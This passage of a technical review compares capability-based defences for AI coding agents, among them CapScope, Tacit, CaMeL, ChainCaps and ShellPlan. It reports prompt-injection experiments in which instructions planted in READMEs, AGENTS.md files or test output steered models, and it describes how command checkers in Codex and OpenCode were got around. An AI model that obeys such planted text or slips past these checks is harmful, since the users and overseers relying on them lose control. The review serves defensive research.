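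The homework-grading scripts show the same loss of precision. Moore and colleagues first ran an unmodified 61-line Bash script in one SHILL sandbox. The sandbox protected the server and the tests. But Bash needed access to all the submissions, and every program it started shared that access, so a student's program could read another student's homework. Only the version rewritten in SHILL prevented this, by running each step in a separate sandbox with capabilities for one student's files.

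Test runners, build tools and package managers are also interpreters in this sense, and coding agents do much of their work through them. A harness can limit the loss by giving each run only what that run needs, as the rewritten grader did. But Moore and colleagues translated their script by hand, once, for a task they understood in advance. A coding agent writes new shell commands at every turn, so either the harness would have to work out which capabilities each command needs, or the model would have to write in a language that passes capabilities explicitly.

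## What have capability-based agent tools shown in tests?

Researchers have built agent tools of both kinds. In CapScope, the harness works out which permissions each agent needs. In Tacit, the model writes in a language that tracks capabilities. Several related designs use the word "capability" more loosely, so it matters whether the model in each design still names files and programs with strings, and whether the design keeps fixed the ambient execution state that gives those strings their meaning.

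### CapScope and permissions for each agent

Some coding agents split a job among several agents. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, might have one sub-agent run the tests and another edit the source code. If they all share one set of permissions, the agent that reads a planted instruction in the test output can also edit source files, because the editing agent needs that permission. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present CapScope, which gives each agent its own permissions:

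1. Before any agent reads a file or runs a command, CapScope shows a language model the user's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts what the task will need to read, write and run.
2. The harness checks this prediction, turns it into a ceiling for the whole task, and freezes it.
3. When the orchestrator delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The harness grants only those that fall under the ceiling.
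4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

A permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test on the arguments of a tool call. A call goes ahead if the agent holds a pair with the right effect type whose test accepts the arguments. A sub-agent can receive (e, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (e, φ) such that, for all arguments a,

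φ′(a) implies φ(a).

Despite the paper's title, φ is still a rule about names. For a file, it resolves the path and checks that the result lies in a permitted folder. For a command, it splits the line into parts and compares the first words of each part with a list. Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system, because the model still refers to resources by string. A permission to run `docfmt` would cover the word `docfmt`, and PATH would still determine which version ran.

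The CapScope tests used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Each run included an instruction planted in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md (a file of instructions for agents), a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible that the repair didn't need, such as writing to a project file, and the action left a marker on disk. Three trials of each combination of project, place and one of four sets of permissions made 300 runs.

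| Permissions | Injected action happened | Repairs completed | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| A policy for each task, shared by its agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy made almost no difference because it listed familiar dangers, such as password files and destructive commands, while the injected actions were ordinary project work. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, but the harness allowed it in only three. The low count is therefore mostly due to the harness refusing calls, rather than the model becoming more suspicious.

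All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md. Bouras and colleagues say such failures can happen because a grant is wider than the step requires, or because the planted text influences how the orchestrator describes a step, so that the harness grants the permission the attacker wants. The upper limit on permissions is fixed before an attacker's text arrives, but the text can still affect which permissions the harness grants within that limit.

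Runs with CapScope took more than twice as long as runs with no policy, partly because agents often retried refused actions. Seven repairs failed. In two, the initial prediction left out a write permission that the repair needed. In two more, the test-running agent proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached the agent that could make it. The other three had passing tests but ran out of time.

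The drop from 33 to 3 is too large to attribute to chance, but it comes from one model, Qwen3.5-flash, and five one-bug projects. The attacks relied only on persuading the model. None changed a variable, an alias or PATH, or hid hostile code in the tests themselves. Bouras and colleagues leave the transitive effects of permitted commands to a sandbox. They also leave some reads to it, because permitted commands such as `grep` can look outside the folders an agent may read.

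### Permissions that expire

CapScope limits who holds a permission, but a permission can also remain after the reason for granting it has ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this with Portico, which gives the agent a temporary handle when a subtask needs another file. Portico revokes the handle when a specified event occurs, such as the tests passing, much as a caretaker revokes access to an object.

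Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never cancelled it. Both completed the same tasks. Portico refused all 10 attempts to reuse an old handle, while the other version allowed all 10. This mainly confirms that cancellation works as designed.

A handle is closer to a true capability than CapScope's rules are, because an agent can't make up a handle. But each handle stands for a resource that the task's written contract names by path. The study kept the machine and its sandbox the same throughout, so it didn't test what happens when that path later points to a different resource.

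### Tacit and what its compiler rejects

Tacit, by Odersky and colleagues, replaces most tool calls with short programs. The agent writes them in Scala 3, a programming language whose compiler checks types before anything runs. A type normally describes a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text. With the extension that Tacit uses, the type also lists the capabilities that a value holds on to, so the compiler can tell which resources a piece of code could use. It rejects:

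- code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare;
- code that tries to keep a file-system capability after the block of code that received it has ended;
- code that handles secret data with a function able to print, write files or use the network;
- language features that could hide a capability, such as unchecked conversions between types.

Suppose the technical writer marks `drafts` as secret. The agent can write code that counts the words in a draft, or ask a separate trusted model to summarise it, but the result stays in a sealed wrapper. If the agent prints the result, the writer sees it and the agent sees only a placeholder. The compiler would reject a program that sent the draft to a website.

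Odersky and colleagues tested agents on a project containing passwords and other secrets. Each model faced 131 trials, made up of 12 ordinary tasks combined with 10 injections each and 11 requests for the secrets, made directly or under a false pretext. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Neither model completed fewer ordinary tasks with the wrapper.

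Models also performed about as well when they had to write Scala. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, three models did slightly better with Tacit than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Tacit and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. At most 8% of the customer-service programs needed another attempt after a compiler error. Models therefore seem able to work in a capability language, at least on these tasks.

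Tacit is the closest of these systems to an object-capability design, but it still uses strings in two places. An agent that holds the capability for a folder names files within it by path, and the library checks at run time that the path stays inside the folder. Tacit's treatment of symlinks depends on that check, which the compiler can't verify. The agent also lists outside programs by name when it requests permission to run them.

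The second use of strings is the more serious one for coding. Scala's rules no longer apply to an outside program once it starts, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then only as strong as the allow-list's. They recommend adding a sandbox. Tacit's interface takes a program's name and arguments separately, so an alias would probably not interfere unless the agent could run a shell. But the interface provides no way to set the program's environment variables or specify which file its name resolves to. The wrong version of `docfmt`, or one that read an unexpected line width, would still run.

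### CaMeL's separation of control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection that also uses the word "capability". *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how CaMeL works. One language model plans the task by writing a program. A second model extracts values from untrusted text but can't give the planner instructions. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and tags every value. Before each tool call, it applies policies that take the tags into account.

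If a user asks CaMeL to pay the bill in an email, the plan contains one payment. Hostile text in the email can change the account number that the second model extracts, but it can't add a second action. The policies are meant to catch the altered account number. A capability in CaMeL is therefore a tag that limits how a piece of data can be used, not an object capability.

Odersky and colleagues list their AgentDojo results for Tacit beside CaMeL's published results. The benchmark covers banking, office work, Slack messaging and travel booking. Each model faced 963 injection attempts.

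| Model and system | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed | Office | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 0 | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tacit | 0 | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini-high, CaMeL | 1 | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini-high, Tacit | 1 | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

The Tacit paper describes the two systems' completion rates as comparable, which understates some large differences. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL is 28 points ahead on office tasks and 21 points ahead on Slack tasks, while Tacit is ahead on travel tasks with Gemini. The benchmark can't show which system is more secure. Tacit's single security failure was arguably not one, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that mentioned the attacker's choice, and AgentDojo counts matching text as a success for the attacker.

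Later studies confirm that few attacks succeed against CaMeL but find that it completes far fewer tasks. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), about 1–2% of attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 13.3% of tasks even without attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks. In the same paper, PromptArmor, which looks for injected text, let 7.5% of attacks succeed but kept task completion at 90%. This paper's percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only two attacks.

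*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL with its policies on and off, and attributes the loss to the policies. CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on but completed far fewer tasks, while turning them off let some injections through. In two trials, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a program that let the file's text determine which tools to call. Developers often make similar requests of coding agents, such as asking one to set up a project by following its README.

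Part of the difficulty is that the planner writes its program before it sees what any tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the planner needs a description of each tool's output format to do reasonably well. Results also depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that in some tasks an injection is harmless to any planner that ignores untrusted data, while other tasks can't be completed unless that data guides the next step. Debugging is the second kind of task, because each command depends on the last error message.

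CaMeL's original tests involved web and email agents, as Bouras and colleagues note, so the results show little about shells. Its tags apply to a path string, not to the file the path resolves to. If the writer's own request mentions `docs/intro.md`, the path comes from a trusted source, even if somebody has replaced the page with a symlink.

### ChainCaps and a prototype from Brown University

ChainCaps also attaches permissions to data. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give every value a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. If a tool t combines values x₁ to xₖ into a result y, then

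B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where B is a value's budget and Pass(t) is the most that the tool's description lets its results do. A summary of public news and private salaries can therefore go only where both sources could go. Because nobody can tell which part of a model's context influenced its output, ChainCaps also narrows the budget of new output by everything the model has read.

On 82 tasks with five models, ChainCaps cut the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. The result depended heavily on the tool descriptions. In a separate comparison, ChainCaps blocked every attack when it used expert descriptions. With naive ones, it blocked only 27.3%, and agents completed just half of the harmless tasks.

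ChainCaps is a proxy between the agent and its tools, so it can inspect the messages they exchange but not what happens inside a command. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts and shell commands. A budget also identifies a permitted destination by a string, such as a folder's path, and ChainCaps does nothing to keep that string referring to the same destination.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that focuses on the tools' own code. A program analyses a tool's source code in advance and lists every type of effect the tool could have, such as writing files. The tool's developer then wraps each of those effects in a small sandbox, which receives a new policy with every call. The analysis also confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect.

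Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded coding sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version. Their prototype made the right decision in all six cases, compared with five for the code analysis alone and three for a single sandbox with one fixed policy. This is more a demonstration than a test, because six cases chosen by the designers can't establish a failure rate, and the prototype received a suitable policy for each call, so it did not have to generate one.

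The analysis can't examine what happens inside shell commands, but the prototype handles them in a way that suits the problem of ambient state rather well. It runs the command with temporary file writes, then compares those writes with the policy before making them permanent. Like other sandboxes, it therefore checks a command after the shell has resolved its names. If the policy made `docs` read-only, the prototype could discard the forgotten alias's change to the page. But it would not detect that the wrong version of `docfmt` had printed a page, because printing writes no file.

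### ShellPlan and the string checkers of eight agents

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison with string rules. Li ran commands through the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents, including Codex, Gemini CLI and Roo Code, and through a real Bash shell in an isolated container. A checker failed if it allowed a command whose observed effects broke the policy.

All eight checkers let through some programs that normally only inspect files but can write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. In Codex, a matching allow rule also switched off a read-only sandbox that would have prevented the damage. Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details while they work on fixes.

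Li's alternative, ShellPlan, accepts only a strict subset of Bash. It translates a command once into a structured plan, checks each program's arguments against a description of what they do, and then starts the programs without a shell. Nothing parses the text a second time, so the command can't run under a different interpretation from the one the harness approved.

| Test | ShellPlan | Comparison |
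|---|---|---|
| Six collections of attack commands, 4,174 in all | Allowed none | Roo Code's checker allowed 28–93%, depending on the collection |
| 90 attack runs with ten models | No attack succeeded | 62 succeeded with no check |
| 100 harmless runs with ten models | 74 completed | 93 completed with no check |

The drawbacks mostly affected smaller models, which had more trouble rewriting a refused command. The six strongest models completed 56 of their 60 harmless runs.

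ShellPlan runs commands without a shell, so aliases and shell functions have no effect. In Li's threat model, symlinks in the workspace may be hostile, but inherited environment variables and programs installed outside the workspace are trusted. The tests therefore don't cover environment variables, including PATH, that an attacker has influenced. Command sequences that change directory remain a limitation. The model still writes command lines and ShellPlan decides whether to accept them, so ShellPlan isn't an object-capability system.

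### AuthorityLens and control over shell state

It also matters whether an agent can change the ambient state at all. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or deploying software. For 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, it identifies which participants (an agent, the user or a model that reviews requests) could bring about each outcome.

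One group of 31 outcomes, called "Shell state and command resolution", overlaps closely with the ambient execution state. It includes adding or removing an alias, passing a variable on to later programs, changing directory, and changing which program file the shell remembers for a command. These entries measure whether a configuration lets someone read or change the state and how many participants that requires, but not whether a permission rule then misjudges the next command.

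In one of Codex's modes, a second model called Guardian reviews risky requests. Guardian's own permissions are described as read-only, but Chen and colleagues found that it could make 27 kinds of changes without anyone's approval, 18 of them to the state of an existing shell. The read-only setting protected files but not aliases or variables. Cursor's developers had left a similar gap when they exempted shell built-ins from the allow-list.

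Across all 599 outcomes, shell access mattered more than a mode's name. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks ordinary use of the file-editing tool but leaves the shell available, and it could achieve the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the number of achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around the checks that Codex and OpenCode run on a command's text, and reported them privately to the developers in September 2026. In Codex's two modes with approvals, getting past the check let the agent delete files in the workspace without review, but the sandbox still protected files elsewhere. OpenCode put no sandbox around its shell, so files outside the workspace were exposed too.

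### The results side by side

| System | Does the model still name resources by string? | Ambient state that the design deals with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Yes | Symlinks, when its file tools check a path | Injected action in 3 of 75 runs, against 33 to 47 |
| Portico | Partly, because handles stand for named resources | None tested | Refused 10 of 10 expired handles, against 0 of 10 |
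| Tacit | Yes, within a granted folder or list of programs | Probably aliases, if the agent can't run a shell | No leaks in 262 trials, against 13 without the wrapper |
| CaMeL | Yes, with tags on the values | None | About 1–3% of attacks succeeded in two later studies, with 13–28% of tasks completed |
| ChainCaps | Yes | None | 0–4.8% of attacks succeeded, against 25–68% |
| Brown University prototype | Yes | All five, but only where they affect the files a shell command writes | Right in 6 of 6 cases, against 3 for a fixed sandbox |
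| ShellPlan | Yes, in commands that it translates once | Aliases and shell functions | Allowed none of 4,174 attack commands |

No study found so far compares an object-capability tool with a string allow-list across the five kinds of state. CapScope's tests include string policies, but CapScope is also a set of rules on names. Odersky and colleagues compared Tacit with unprotected secrets and with ordinary tool calls, not with an allow-list. Li compared string checkers with a design that assumes the environment can be trusted.

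CapScope's advantage over a shared policy can't come from abandoning names, because both used them. It suggests that giving each agent less authority helps even when the rules are imperfect. Tacit's results suggest that a capability language needn't make agents much less useful. But CapScope, Tacit, ChainCaps and the Brown University prototype all lose some of their guarantees when a shell command or outside program starts, which is where environment variables, aliases and PATH have most of their effect. Good scores on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence that these tools would prevent the `docfmt` mishaps.

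A direct test would keep the tasks and commands the same, change one part of the state at a time, and count how often a command's effect fell outside what the user had permitted. It would need at least three versions of the harness: one with an allow-list, one with the same allow-list inside a sandbox, and one built on object capabilities. Without the second version, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from the capabilities or from the operating system's boundary.
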